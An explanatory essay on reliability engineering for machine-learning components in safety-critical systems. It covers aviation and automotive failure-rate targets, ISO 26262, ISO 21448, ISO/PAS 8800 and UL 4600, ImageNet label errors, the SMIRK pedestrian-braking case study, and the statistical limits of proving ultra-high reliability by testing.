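# Reliability engineering for machine-learning systems whose performance ceiling is unknown

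## Reliability targets, learned components and the meaning of an unknown ceiling

Reliability engineers predict how often a system will fail, reduce that rate, and show that the result is good enough. In aviation, nuclear power and the car industry, they first settle what rate of failure people will tolerate, then design to that figure and gather evidence that the design meets it. A machine-learning component, or learned component, is software whose behaviour comes from adjusting millions or billions of numbers until the output roughly matches a set of examples, rather than from rules written by a programmer. Developers use such components to find pedestrians in camera images, read X-rays and control robots. Learned components fit badly into the traditional process because they make mistakes far more often than its targets permit, and nobody knows how far present methods can reduce those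 mistakes.

### Reliability, safety and nines

Reliability is the probability that a system does what it has to do, for a stated time or number of uses and under stated conditions. Engineers often work instead with the failure rate, which is the expected number of failures per hour, per mile or per use. They also count "nines", where three nines means success 99.9% of the time and nine nines means one failure in a billion. These figures mean very little without a unit. A camera system that processes ten images a second processes 36,000 an hour, so a component with three nines per image makes an average of 36 mistakes an hour.

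Safety differs from reliability. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines risk as a function of how often harm occurs and how severe it is. It considers a system safe when its risk is below the tolerable level, which is the level society accepts in a given context. ISO 26262, the car industry's main safety standard, similarly defines safety as "absence of unreasonable risk" (quoted in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, 2018). An automatic brake that works exactly as designed on every trip is reliable, but it can still be unsafe if the design takes no account of an overturned lorry. A system can also be safe even though some of its parts are unreliable. For example, a plant that shuts down when any two of its three pressure sensors signal danger is still protected after one sensor breaks.

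### What the targets are

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems in any industry, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 the strictest. The level determines how rigorously a team must develop and check the function, and for hardware it also sets a band of permissible failure rates. *Concepts and Requirements*, a set of university notes on Marvin Rausand's textbook about safety-critical systems, gives the standard's bands in failures per use for functions that have to act no more than once a year, and in dangerous failures per hour for functions that act more often or continuously.

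The notes use a fire pump as an example. It fails to start 2% of the time, and once running it breaks down at a rate of 0.01 per hour. If a fire takes three hours to put out, the pump fails in about 5% of fires. A site with one fire every 20 years would therefore have one unextinguished fire about every 400 years. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many people the fire would kill.

In aviation, the reliability target depends on how severe the consequences of a failure would be. The US Federal Aviation Administration's advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024) grades failure conditions from minor to catastrophic, where catastrophic means several deaths and usually the loss of the aircraft. A catastrophic condition must have an average probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less, and no single failure may cause one. According to the International Federation of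 Airworthiness, this number comes from dividing a rate of one accident per ten million flight hours by the assumed number of potentially fatal failure conditions in a large aircraft, about 100.

Engineers assign each hazard in a car an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D (the strictest), based on its severity, likelihood and controllability. For example, an airbag that fires without cause is rated D, while the loss of both rear lights is rated A. According to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018), the hourly figures for cars cover only random hardware faults.

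| Field | Grade | Failures per hour | Failures per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, each failure condition | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | – |
| | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | – |
| | Major | 10⁻⁵ | – |
| | Minor | 10⁻³ | – |
| Cars, random hardware faults | ASIL D | 10⁻⁸ | – |
| | ASIL C and B | 10⁻⁷ | – |
| General industry | SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| | SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| | SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
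| | SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |

Each of these numbers is only part of its grade. The FAA treats its own numbers as guidelines, and meeting them is some evidence of compliance, though not necessarily enough.

### The gap, and what the 97% measures

A National Academies committee writes that today's best computer-vision algorithm classifies 97.0% of images correctly on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, whereas a common baseline for a safety-critical system is an error rate of 10⁻⁹. George Pappas, who chaired the committee, made the same comparison in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025), saying that machine-learning researchers may be happy with 95 or 97 percent, while safety engineers would like nine nines.

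The comparison is broadly fair, but it uses both figures loosely. The committee's footnote for the 97.0% leads to *EfficientNet* (Tan and Le, 2019), so "today's best" was six years old when the committee published the comparison. The figure is also a top-5 score, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the model's five best guesses. The same model's top-1 accuracy, which counts only the first guess, was 84.3%. Top-1 accuracy is more relevant to a car deciding whether to brake, because a model that ranks "pedestrian" fourth is little help. The committee gives the 10⁻⁹ without a unit. In the aviation guidance, it is a rate per flight hour for one failure condition of a whole aircraft, which can't be compared with an accuracy per image without knowing how many images the system handles in an hour.

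*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) converts hourly failure limits into error rates per image. At ten images a second, a system processes 36,000 an hour. The most lenient aviation grade in Lohn's table with a definite figure permits 10⁻³ failures per hour, or about 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ errors per image, which requires an accuracy of roughly 0.99999997. The most lenient car grade, at 10⁻⁶ failures per hour, is a thousand times stricter. The best ImageNet models of 2020 had top-1 accuracies in the high 80s and top-5 accuracies in the high 90s, in percent. Lohn estimates that even at the top-5 accuracy, a model could attempt only about one image every ten hours and stay within the lenient aviation grade.

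Image recognition has improved since 2020, but not by enough to matter here. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation images from scratch and tested ten models on the result. The best model, EVA-02, reached 91.4% top-1 accuracy under a lenient rule that accepts any valid label when a picture shows several objects. At 36,000 images an hour, an 8.6% error rate means about 3,100 errors an hour. The lenient aviation grade allows one failure in a thousand hours, so this error rate is still about three million times too high.

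Lohn's arithmetic is too harsh because it treats every wrong label as a failure of the whole system. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024) point out in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* that many misclassifications in a self-driving car would not be catastrophic, and that other subsystems could catch some of them. For example, mistaking a spaniel for a terrier does not change how the car should brake. Lohn notes that the grades apply to systems and functions, which can be more reliable than their parts, and concedes that reading the grades as plain failure rates does the standards "a disservice".

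The arithmetic also leaves out time. Successive video frames are nearly identical, so a model that misreads a cyclist in one frame will probably misread the same cyclist in the next. Suppose a model errs on 3% of frames. If those errors were independent, the probability of ten misses in a row would be about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶, and a system could simply wait for a better look. If they come in runs of ten seconds, the 1,080 hourly errors form only about 11 episodes, but each lasts long enough to cause a collision. Converting accuracy per image into a rate of dangerous events requires knowing how the errors cluster and which of them matter, and an average over all images shows neither. Thomas Dietterich, another member of the committee, told Frueh that machine-learning researchers have mostly looked at average-case accuracy, whereas safety engineers worry about the worst case, especially where the risk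 is high.

Another objection is that people would fail these tests too, and Lohn grants that ImageNet classifiers already beat humans. But engineers have spent a century designing critical systems and their certification around fallible human operators, and they have not yet done the same for fallible software.

### How a learned component differs from a brake or a chip

Hardware can fail because a part wears out, as a brake pad does, or because of a random event, such as radiation upsetting a chip. *SISSA* (2024), a study of monitoring inside vehicles, models hardware failures with a "bathtub curve": many early failures from manufacturing defects, a long flat stretch of random ones, then a rise as parts wear out. Engineers can measure these failure rates on a test bench and add them up. Software has no such curve. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*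 (2026) gives the example of two parts of a program that wrongly access a shared variable at the same time. The standards use the term "systematic failure" for failures like this, which come from a fault that is present from the first day and that only a design change removes.

Researchers disagree about whether it makes sense to assign a probability to a systematic failure. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments* describes measuring software safety through random failures as technically infeasible and as a distraction from the design faults that cause harm. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) accepts that the standards set no probabilistic targets for software but argues that learned components should have them. Such components will certainly retain some faults, and good techniques exist for estimating how often operation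 will trigger them.

The case for targets seems the better one, provided that everyone is clear about the source of the randomness. A fixed model typically gives the same answer to the same image, so the randomness comes from the situations it encounters on the road. A failure rate therefore applies to a model together with its operational design domain, the set of places, weather, speeds and tasks in which it is meant to work. A rate measured on dry, sunny streets can't be used to predict the rate in snow.

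A brake has a written specification that includes stopping distances, but the National Academies observe that a learned component's specification is its set of training examples. If the examples contain no wheelchairs, a detector that misses wheelchairs has in a sense met its specification. The class definitions can also be unsettled. The annotators who worked with Volkov and colleagues had to decide whether a toy gun is a gun and whether a face in a mirror is a face, and they kept revising the definitions halfway through the job.

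A model's parameters do not wear out, so its failure rate can stay flat for years, but only while its surroundings stay the same. New kinds of vehicle appear on the roads, and the model has not been trained on them. Every copy of the model also has the same faults. Lohn compares this with human operators, whose diversity gives some protection against a whole fleet failing in the same way. However, engineers can test one model far more thoroughly than they could test thousands of drivers. Retraining can repair a fault in every vehicle, but it changes parameters throughout the model, so it can also disturb behaviour that used to be correct. After retraining, earlier test results no longer fully describe the model.

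### Three ceilings

"Performance ceiling" can mean three things, which are easy to confuse because all of them look like an error curve that has gone flat.

The method ceiling is the best reliability a given technique could reach, however much data and effort went into it. The National Academies think it is low for present techniques and call the gap "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone". They point out that cameras cannot see objects hidden behind others, and that training on examples gives no guarantee about new inputs. But this is expert judgement as of the end of 2024, and the committee derives no number for the ceiling. Researchers have also mistaken the plateau of one approach for a general limit before. When Tan and Le increased only a network's depth, width or image resolution, accuracy quickly levelled off after about 80%, but when they scaled all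 three together, it reached 84.3%.

The process ceiling is the best that a particular team can reach with its data, labelling and way of finding and fixing faults. It can be far below the method ceiling, and another team using the same method may exceed it. Poor labelling can lower the process ceiling because a model trained on incorrect labels learns their mistakes. Volkov and colleagues expected trained annotators with good guidelines to produce reliable labels, but found that they did not. On a set of difficult images where GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, disagreed with the annotators, the annotators gave way or adopted its answer in about half the cases.

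The evidence ceiling is the highest reliability that the available tests can demonstrate, whatever the true reliability is. ImageNet's 50,000 validation images can measure error rates only in steps of 1 in 50,000, which is far too coarse for Lohn's 3 in 100 million. Goldman and Tsotsos argue that more images would not help, because the usual error estimates depend on random sampling, and dataset builders do not sample at random from everything a camera might see. They allow exceptions, such as a dataset of every X-ray that one hospital takes in a year. Their argument applies most strongly to photographs from the web, while logged footage from a fixed set of streets is probably closer to the hospital example.

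Faulty labels lower the evidence ceiling further. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) reviewed by hand every remaining mistake that a few top models made on a version of ImageNet that allows several labels per image. Nearly half were not mistakes, while about 40% were obviously wrong. The 2026 relabelling found about 12% of the original labels incorrect, including those on the 3.8% of images that show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. Of the remaining 48,114 images, 4,150 have a wrong original label, so a classifier that was always right would score at most 91.4% against the original labels. EVA-02 scored 91.3%, nearly the same, partly by agreeing with wrong labels. Judged by the corrected labels, 8.6% of its answers on the same images were wrong.

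An engineer who watched only the original benchmark would have seen progress stop at about 91% and might have blamed the method, giving up on a technique that could still improve. The opposite error, mistaking a limit of the method for a shortage of data, means spending years collecting examples that cannot help.

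## How car-industry safety standards have been adapted to machine learning

A car that brakes automatically for pedestrians must stop for anyone in its path, but not when nobody is there. To recognise people in the camera image, developers often use a neural network, a learned component built from layers of simple adjustable units. Five documents are relevant to this braking function.

| Document | Edition | What it covers |
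|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | 2018 | Harm from faults in hardware or software |
| ISO 21448 | 2022 | Harm when every part works as designed |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | December 2024 | Both of the above, adapted to AI components |
| ISO/TS 5083 | 2025 | Design and validation of whole automated driving systems |
| UL 4600 | Third edition, 2023 | The safety argument for a whole driverless vehicle |

### ISO 26262: from hazard to code

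Work under ISO 26262 begins with a hazard analysis, in which engineers list the ways the function could go wrong and the driving situations in which that would hurt someone. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) did this for SMIRK, a pedestrian-braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. They found two hazards: the system can miss a pedestrian or brake hard for something harmless, which they call ghost braking.

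Engineers then grade each hazard on the three scales that determine its ASIL. Severity goes up to S3, for life-threatening or fatal injuries. Exposure, which is how often the situation comes up, goes up to E4. Controllability, which is how easily the driver or other people could still prevent the harm, goes from C1 (easily) to C3 (hardly at all). The standard's table is equivalent to adding the three numbers. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough.

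The ASIL grade of a pedestrian-braking hazard depends heavily on controllability. Suppose a missed pedestrian is rated S3 and, in city traffic, E4. If an attentive driver can nearly always brake in time, controllability is C1 and the hazard gets ASIL B. Without a driver, the same miss is C3 and gets ASIL D. Borg and colleagues judged ghost braking, or braking needlessly, to be slightly less severe than a missed pedestrian but almost impossible for the driver to counteract, so in a driver-assistance system it can get a stricter grade than a missed pedestrian.

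The car-safety standard ISO 26262 grades hazards by Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), but the grade does not specify how often a system may fail. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller et al., 2025) describes the method behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams while the driver looks away but stays ready to take over. In one example with illustrative figures, the car ahead swerves around a vehicle that has stopped between two lanes. The BMW meets this situation once every 50 hours, always crashes if it does not react, and kills someone in a tenth of those crashes. If the team allows 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour for this scenario, the system may fail in at most one encounter in two million. The ISO 26262 table grades the same hazard E2 for exposure, C3 for controllability and S3 for severity, which gives ASIL B, the second-lowest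 level. ASIL B requires the team to use certain development methods, but it does not include the one-in-two-million limit.

After grading the hazards, the team writes a safety goal for each one, such as avoiding a collision with a pedestrian in the car's path, and gives the goal the same ASIL as the hazard. The team breaks each goal down into requirements for the sensors, computers and brakes, then into requirements for individual software units, and writes code for each unit. It then tests the single units first and works up to the whole car, checking each level against its requirements. An assessor should be able to trace any safety-related code back to the hazard that made it necessary.

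The software part of the standard also lists 75 techniques and indicates how strongly it recommends each one at each ASIL. For example, it highly recommends software that degrades gracefully after an error at ASIL C, and at ASIL D it also highly recommends independent channels running in parallel.

### Where a neural network breaks the chain

In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) looked for places where the standard would need to treat a learned component differently from ordinary code. The most serious problem is that tracing code to hazards depends on a complete specification at every level, and it may be impossible to write one for "pedestrian". People recognise pedestrians partly from examples, and a list of rules would probably leave out someone in a carnival costume. The training set used in place of a specification is always incomplete, and fitting the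 network to that set does not verify the network.

Salay and colleagues suggest using partial specifications where possible. For instance, if no pedestrian is more than nine feet tall, software can reject any detection of a taller one. They also want developers to specify what the training set must cover. Both measures would catch some errors, but an assessor still could not trace the network's behaviour to a hazard as they can with ordinary code.

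The standard also requires software made of small units with clear jobs, so that people can understand and check each one. A network trained end to end, from camera image to steering or brake command, has no such units. Its internal parts may come to do recognisable jobs, but retraining on slightly different data can rearrange them arbitrarily. Salay and colleagues therefore recommend using machine learning only for individual components inside a human-designed architecture.

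Of the 75 techniques, 34 apply to individual units, and about 40% of those make no sense for a neural network. One example is the rule against using the same variable name for several purposes, which matters only in program text. Others, such as testing boundary values and deliberately injecting faults, carry over unchanged. The highly recommended techniques that carry over are mostly those for the lower ASILs, so the gap is largest for the most dangerous functions. A year later, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* went through the software requirements one by one, adapting them and proposing new ones to fill gaps.

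Failure analysis applies to machine learning with less change than other parts of the standards. A neural network can have faults that ordinary software cannot, such as a poor training set, but these faults all lead to a wrong output for some input, and engineers already know how to analyse wrong outputs.

Werling and colleagues point out a more practical problem, that ISO 26262 calls for engineers to fix every error they find. Suppose a perception system must detect every pedestrian within 50 metres and locate each one to within one metre. Intensive testing of any current system will always find violations, which engineers can make rarer but cannot eliminate. The standard provides a method for tolerating residual failure rates in hardware, but not in perception.

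### ISO 21448: harm without a fault

A car can hit a pedestrian because low sun dazzles its camera, even if the camera, network and brakes all work as designed. ISO 21448 covers such cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality". It calls the camera's weakness a functional insufficiency and the low sun a triggering condition. A gap in the specification also counts as a functional insufficiency. Werling and colleagues give the example of a car with no requirement to slow down for potholes. An ISO 26262 analysis will not consider potholes in that case, because a car that hits one at speed is not malfunctioning.

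The standard divides driving scenarios into four areas, shown here with examples for pedestrian braking.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | An adult crosses in daylight and the car stops | Low sun hides a pedestrian, as the team has seen in tests |
| **Unknown** | An unusual scene that nobody has tested but the system would handle | A costume that nobody has thought of and the network does not recognise |

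For known hazardous scenarios, engineers change the design or narrow the operational design domain, for example by switching the function off in heavy rain, and then test whether the change works. They search for unknown hazardous scenarios using road driving, simulation and deliberately odd combinations of conditions. Once they find one, they can deal with it as a known scenario. They stop when they judge that the remaining chance of meeting an unknown hazardous scenario is small enough.

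That judgement is the hardest part of the standard to defend. Koopman and Widen (2024) object in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that the standard assumes a team can find enough of the hazardous scenarios before release. This may be impossible if the risk comes from a very large number of rare hazards, and the number of test miles needed to rule them out grows quickly.

Borg and colleagues followed a draft of ISO 21448 and began by restricting the conditions in which their pedestrian braking system, SMIRK, operates. It works only on rural single-lane roads, in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. When radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. To prevent ghost braking (braking without cause), the team added a second network, an anomaly detector, which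 compares the image with the training data and can veto the braking if the image is too unfamiliar.

On 158,066 verification images within 80 metres, the veto cut false detections from 330 to 23 but raised missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. Over all distances, 92% of the additional misses were of the only adult man in the verification set, a construction worker. The detector mostly rejected him, although nobody else in the set had appeared in the training data either. In ISO 21448's terms, his appearance had become a triggering condition.

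The team nevertheless concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements, though whether it met one of them is debatable. The written requirement is that in 99% of five-frame sequences, the system misses a pedestrian in no more than one frame. But the results table uses a threshold of 97%, and SMIRK with its veto achieved 97.7%.

In simulated drives, SMIRK started braking at the first possible moment in all 25 pedestrian scenarios. It still hit the pedestrian in two of them, where the person started only 15 or 20 metres ahead of the car. No component failed in either collision.

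### ISO/PAS 8800: requirements for AI components

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is a "publicly available specification", which is less formal than a full international standard. According to its introduction, AI has too many uses and changes too fast for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptably low risk, so it gives principles from which each project builds its own safety argument. It extends ISO 26262 to malfunctions of AI components and ISO 21448 to their insufficiencies. It also covers some functions outside the scope of ISO 21448, such as a network that optimises an engine. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies only ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 to an AI that estimates a battery's charge, because the system has no complex sensors.

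The British standards body BSI has published a worked example, *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), which applies the specification to a network that detects stop signs. A team building a pedestrian detector would go through the same steps.

Hawkins starts with a limit on how many stop signs the vehicle may miss per 1,000 miles, but gives no figure for it. Each sign appears in many camera frames, so the car has several chances to detect it. Hawkins derives three requirements from the frame rate, the car's speed and its braking distance. The network must detect a sign in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of it, must not confidently report signs that do not exist, and must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

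The next step is to turn these requirements into measurable training targets for machine-learning engineers. Hawkins uses mean average precision, a score that accounts for missed signs and false or badly placed detections, and sets a minimum of 0.90. To count as robust, the network must also keep that score over stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. Because a strength in one respect can offset a weakness in another in a single score, the team has to justify that 0.90 satisfies all three original requirements.

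The next requirements concern the data. Images must resemble those from the car's camera, show signs used in the UK, and include every workable combination of the listed conditions. Labels must enclose the whole sign, even when part of it is hidden, and all types of sign must appear equally often. Hawkins's roughly 52,000 images come from German roads, so the team removes signs irrelevant in Britain. It also merges rare wildlife warnings into one class, discards surplus speed-limit signs, and adds synthetic rain because too few images show heavy rain.

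The team then trains many candidate networks, starting from one that an autonomous truck used, and picks the one with the best trade-off between missed signs and false detections. People who took no part in development assemble a separate verification set, which includes difficult combinations such as fog, poor light and a partly hidden sign. The chosen network keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze setting of 0.5. If this is not enough, the team can improve the network or agree with the vehicle's designers that the car will not drive in thicker fog.

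The first step in this chain is the weakest, because accuracy per frame does not determine how many signs the car will miss. Suppose a network detects 19 out of 20 signs in every frame where they appear, but never detects the twentieth. If each sign appears in the same number of frames, the network scores 95%, but the car could drive past one stop sign in 20. SMIRK's requirement on sequences of five frames handles this better, because it limits how often misses can cluster.

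Werling and colleagues criticise ISO/PAS 8800 because teams can apply it only after someone has converted the whole vehicle's tolerable risk into an error rate for the component. The older standards are vague about how to do this for cars of Level 3 and above. ISO/PAS 8800 also recommends the same methods for every ASIL, so a higher grade does not lead to stricter development of the network.

BMW estimated the risk by simulation. In the example of the vehicle between two lanes, the first design would have caused about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ severe or fatal injuries per hour, more than seven times the illustrative rate for human drivers in all scenarios combined. The team reduced the risk without improving the network, by limiting how much faster the car may drive than the traffic in the next lane.

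ISO/PAS 8800 also requires the manufacturer to collect data from the road after release, re-examine its safety argument and reapprove any retrained network. Hawkins's example does not cover this stage. Werling and colleagues describe a team that works around the clock, analysing every time a car in the fleet stopped itself because the driver did not take over or the system could not continue safely. If incidents cluster on one stretch of road, the company can switch the function off there.

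ISO/PAS 8800 may already need extending to cover large language models in vehicles. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds that the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 are incomplete for these models, and that ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on keeping their behaviour in line with human values.

### Safety cases and the new UN rules

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For pedestrian braking, the top claim might be that the car poses no unreasonable risk to pedestrians. Supporting claims would cover the training data, the test results and what happens when the camera fails, each with its own evidence. The SMIRK team followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York for building safety cases for machine learning, and had to produce 34 items even for one component in near-ideal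 conditions.

UL 4600, an American standard, applies the same approach to a whole driverless vehicle. Developers define "safe" in their own safety case and argue that the vehicle meets that definition. The standard includes long lists of prompts that make it harder for them to overlook an awkward subject. It also strongly recommends adding up the risks from all hazards. Under ISO 26262, companies tend to assess hazards one at a time, and many small risks that each seem acceptable could add up to a large one.

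UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators, which measure whether the safety case still holds once the vehicle is in use. For example, if the safety case for a braking system relies on the network missing no more than one pedestrian in 10,000, the company has to keep checking the miss rate on the road.

In 2025, ISO published ISO/TS 5083, which was still a draft when ISO/PAS 8800 came out. It gives guidance on whole automated driving systems, and its Annex B applies ISO/PAS 8800 to them, so the safety argument for the neural network becomes part of the vehicle's safety case. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025), a survey of research and standards, agrees that safety cases are useful but calls for a new kind of integrity level designed for AI.

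Regulators have also adopted the safety case. On June 24, 2026, the United Nations adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). Manufacturers must have an audited system for managing safety throughout the vehicle's life, provide structured evidence that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, and monitor and report its performance in use. UN News (2026) adds that simulators and other test environments must meet strict credibility criteria. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, Japan's representative told a UN session in March that the drafts relied more on these elements than on strict pass/fail tests.

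A UN official said in Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) that Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, the UK and the United States had endorsed the regulation. Reports conflict on when it takes effect. ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* gives about a month after adoption, while a summary on The Straits Times' page gives January 2027. The dates may differ because the UN prepared two legal texts, a Global Technical Regulation and a UN Regulation, which may have different timetables.

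Aviation has the same difficulty with neural networks. Its established software guidance, DO-178C, requires more rigorous development when a failure would be more severe, but gives no failure rate for software. At the strictest level, engineers trace requirements to code and test every condition that can affect a decision, which reveals little about a network whose behaviour comes from training. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has therefore developed "learning assurance", which requires evidence about the data, the training process and the network's performance on unseen inputs. Its 2024 guidance covered AI that assists people or works alongside them, but not AI that acts on its own. In November 2025, the agency opened a consultation on its first proposed rules for AI.

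### What compliance is evidence of

Software safety standards record what experienced engineers agree is good practice, based on methods that worked in past projects. Werling and colleagues explain that the car industry relies on such standards because there is no generally accepted way to validate software reliability statistically. Safety-critical neural networks have far fewer past projects to draw on than ordinary software, which has decades of them, so it is less certain that a good process will lead to a reliable product.

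The process still helps teams find real problems. When reviewers formally inspected SMIRK's requirements, they added two that the team had left out: recognising pedestrians of any size and recognising pedestrians of any appearance. A company that has never done such a review has little reason to believe its requirements are complete.

Complying with a safety standard does not show that a system meets a target failure rate. SMIRK must recognise pedestrians within 80 metres with 93% accuracy. Its developers took that figure from an example in the AMLAS guidance and then checked it in their own simulations, but they did not derive it from a tolerable number of deaths or injuries. A team could follow every step in ISO/PAS 8800 and still release a network that fails a thousand times too often, if it set the wrong target or tested on unrepresentative images. Evidence about the failure rate has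 to come from tests and use on the road.

### Whether "safety" is too narrow a word

ISO 26262 defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, where risk covers only physical injury to people. Koopman and Widen argue that this definition suits cars with human drivers, because the drivers obey the law, make way for others and notice when conditions have become too difficult. A driverless car has to do all of this itself.

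Koopman and Widen give the example of robotaxis in San Francisco that got in the way of emergency crews, in 74 incidents reported by the city's fire department. A car that stops in its lane because its software cannot determine what to do has not hit anyone and may be working as designed, but it can still delay a fire engine behind it. They also imagine a technology that halves total road deaths while doubling the number of pedestrians killed. This would greatly reduce total risk, but many people would not accept it.

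One proposal would define acceptable safety as meeting a set of constraints. Low overall risk would usually be one constraint, and others could forbid a car to break traffic law or to shift danger onto a vulnerable group. Losses would include damage to property, the environment and society. The definition of a safety case would no longer be limited to a given environment, because a driverless car must also respond acceptably when it is outside its operational design domain.

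There are good reasons to keep the narrower definitions, at least for components. Engineers can rate a hazard's severity, exposure and controllability only if they know what harm they are rating, and these ratings do not capture an unfair pattern of accidents. If the constraints depend on what everyone affected will accept, the list also has no obvious end. Koopman and Widen themselves accept that designers cannot assess every such risk before release, and that ISO 26262 might be right to keep narrower terms as long as it does not prevent teams from using broader ones.

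Another defence of the present wording is that it can already be read broadly. ISO 26262 defines unreasonable risk by reference to society's moral concepts, which could cover a blocked fire engine or a doubling of pedestrian deaths. Koopman and Widen reply that companies concerned mainly with compliance have a strong incentive to choose the cheapest interpretation. Their reply is a convincing reason to write the broader duties into standards for whole vehicles, such as UL 4600, because the company that decides where a car should stop when its software is uncertain has far more influence over whether it blocks a fire engine than the engineers who train its pedestrian detector.

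## How much reliability testing can prove

A team that has tested an emergency brake 1,000 times without a failure cannot conclude that the brake fails less than once in 1,000 uses. A brake that fails exactly that often has a 37% chance of passing all 1,000 tests, so the team may have been lucky. Ruling out luck takes more tests, and the strictest aviation targets require more than anyone could run.

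### The rule of three

If trials are independent and each fails with probability p, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers often ask for 95% confidence, which means choosing n so that a system with failure probability p would have at most a 5% chance of passing all n trials. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so n is about 3/p, which is known as the rule of three.

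Showing that a system meets a target of 10⁻³ failures per use takes about 3,000 uses in a row without a failure, which a team could manage on a test track. For a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, it takes three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for a single system, or 340 years for a thousand copies running day and night.

Good systems often fail this test too. A brake whose failure rate is exactly at the target has only a 5% chance of passing. One that is three times better than the target still has a nearly two-in-three chance of failing at least once during the test, and a brake needs to be almost 60 times better to pass with 95% probability. The team can allow for one failure by testing longer, which raises the requirement from 3/p to about 4.7/p, but a brake that only just meets the target will still rarely pass.

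The rule also assumes that each trial is drawn at random from the operational profile, the mix of situations the system will meet in use, with their frequencies. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes tests that estimate reliability from tests that look for faults. A team looking for faults picks difficult inputs on purpose, so its pass rate doesn't estimate how reliable the system will be in use.

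Most image collections don't meet this condition either. Goldman and Tsotsos note that the builders of these collections usually fill a quota of pictures for each class from a search engine or a photographer. Surveys that filled quotas of people in a similar way produced significantly different results from random samples in which most people responded. Classifying 3,000 such pictures correctly therefore doesn't justify claiming that a detector's failure rate is below 10⁻³.

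### The 1993 arguments about software

In 1993, two pairs of researchers used this arithmetic to make a general case against proving very high software reliability by testing. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center considered a system whose allowed probability of failure is 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission, which corresponds to a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. A tester who ran one copy until it failed would wait 1.1 million years on average. With 10,000 copies, the average wait for the first failure would be 114 years, and the tester would have only that failure from which to estimate a rate.

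Butler and Finelli assume that each input has the same constant probability of triggering a failure. If that probability changed during a mission, testers would have to measure it separately for each stage, which would take longer still.

Having three teams write the program separately and letting the versions vote does not get around the limits of testing, because the system's failure rate depends on whether the versions fail independently. Suppose each version fails once in a million executions. If the failures are independent, two versions fail together in about three executions per trillion, and at one execution a second the voting system fails about 10⁻⁸ times an hour. Without independence, the rate could be anywhere from zero to 10⁻² an hour. Butler and Finelli show how easily a team could miss the dependence between failures. If single versions fail 10⁻⁴ times an hour and pairs fail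 together 10⁻⁵ times an hour, a year of testing will most likely reveal no joint failure. A team that then assumed independence would calculate a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁸, over 300 times too low. Butler and Finelli also reject growth models, which extrapolate from the falling failure rate of a program under repair, because the last faults are so rare that finding them takes too long.

They allow one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs. If a system handles only one input a day and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, testing to the same standard takes 1.3 years rather than 1.1 million. An emergency shutdown system might qualify, but a flight controller that reads its sensors ten times a second does not, and neither does a car's camera.

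In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate how confident an observer should be in a system that has run for a long time without failing. They assume that the failure rate is constant but unknown, and that the observer starts with no opinion about it. After t hours without a failure, the observer's probability that the system will survive another s hours is t/(t + s). This equals one half when s equals t, so even odds of surviving another billion hours require a billion hours without a failure.

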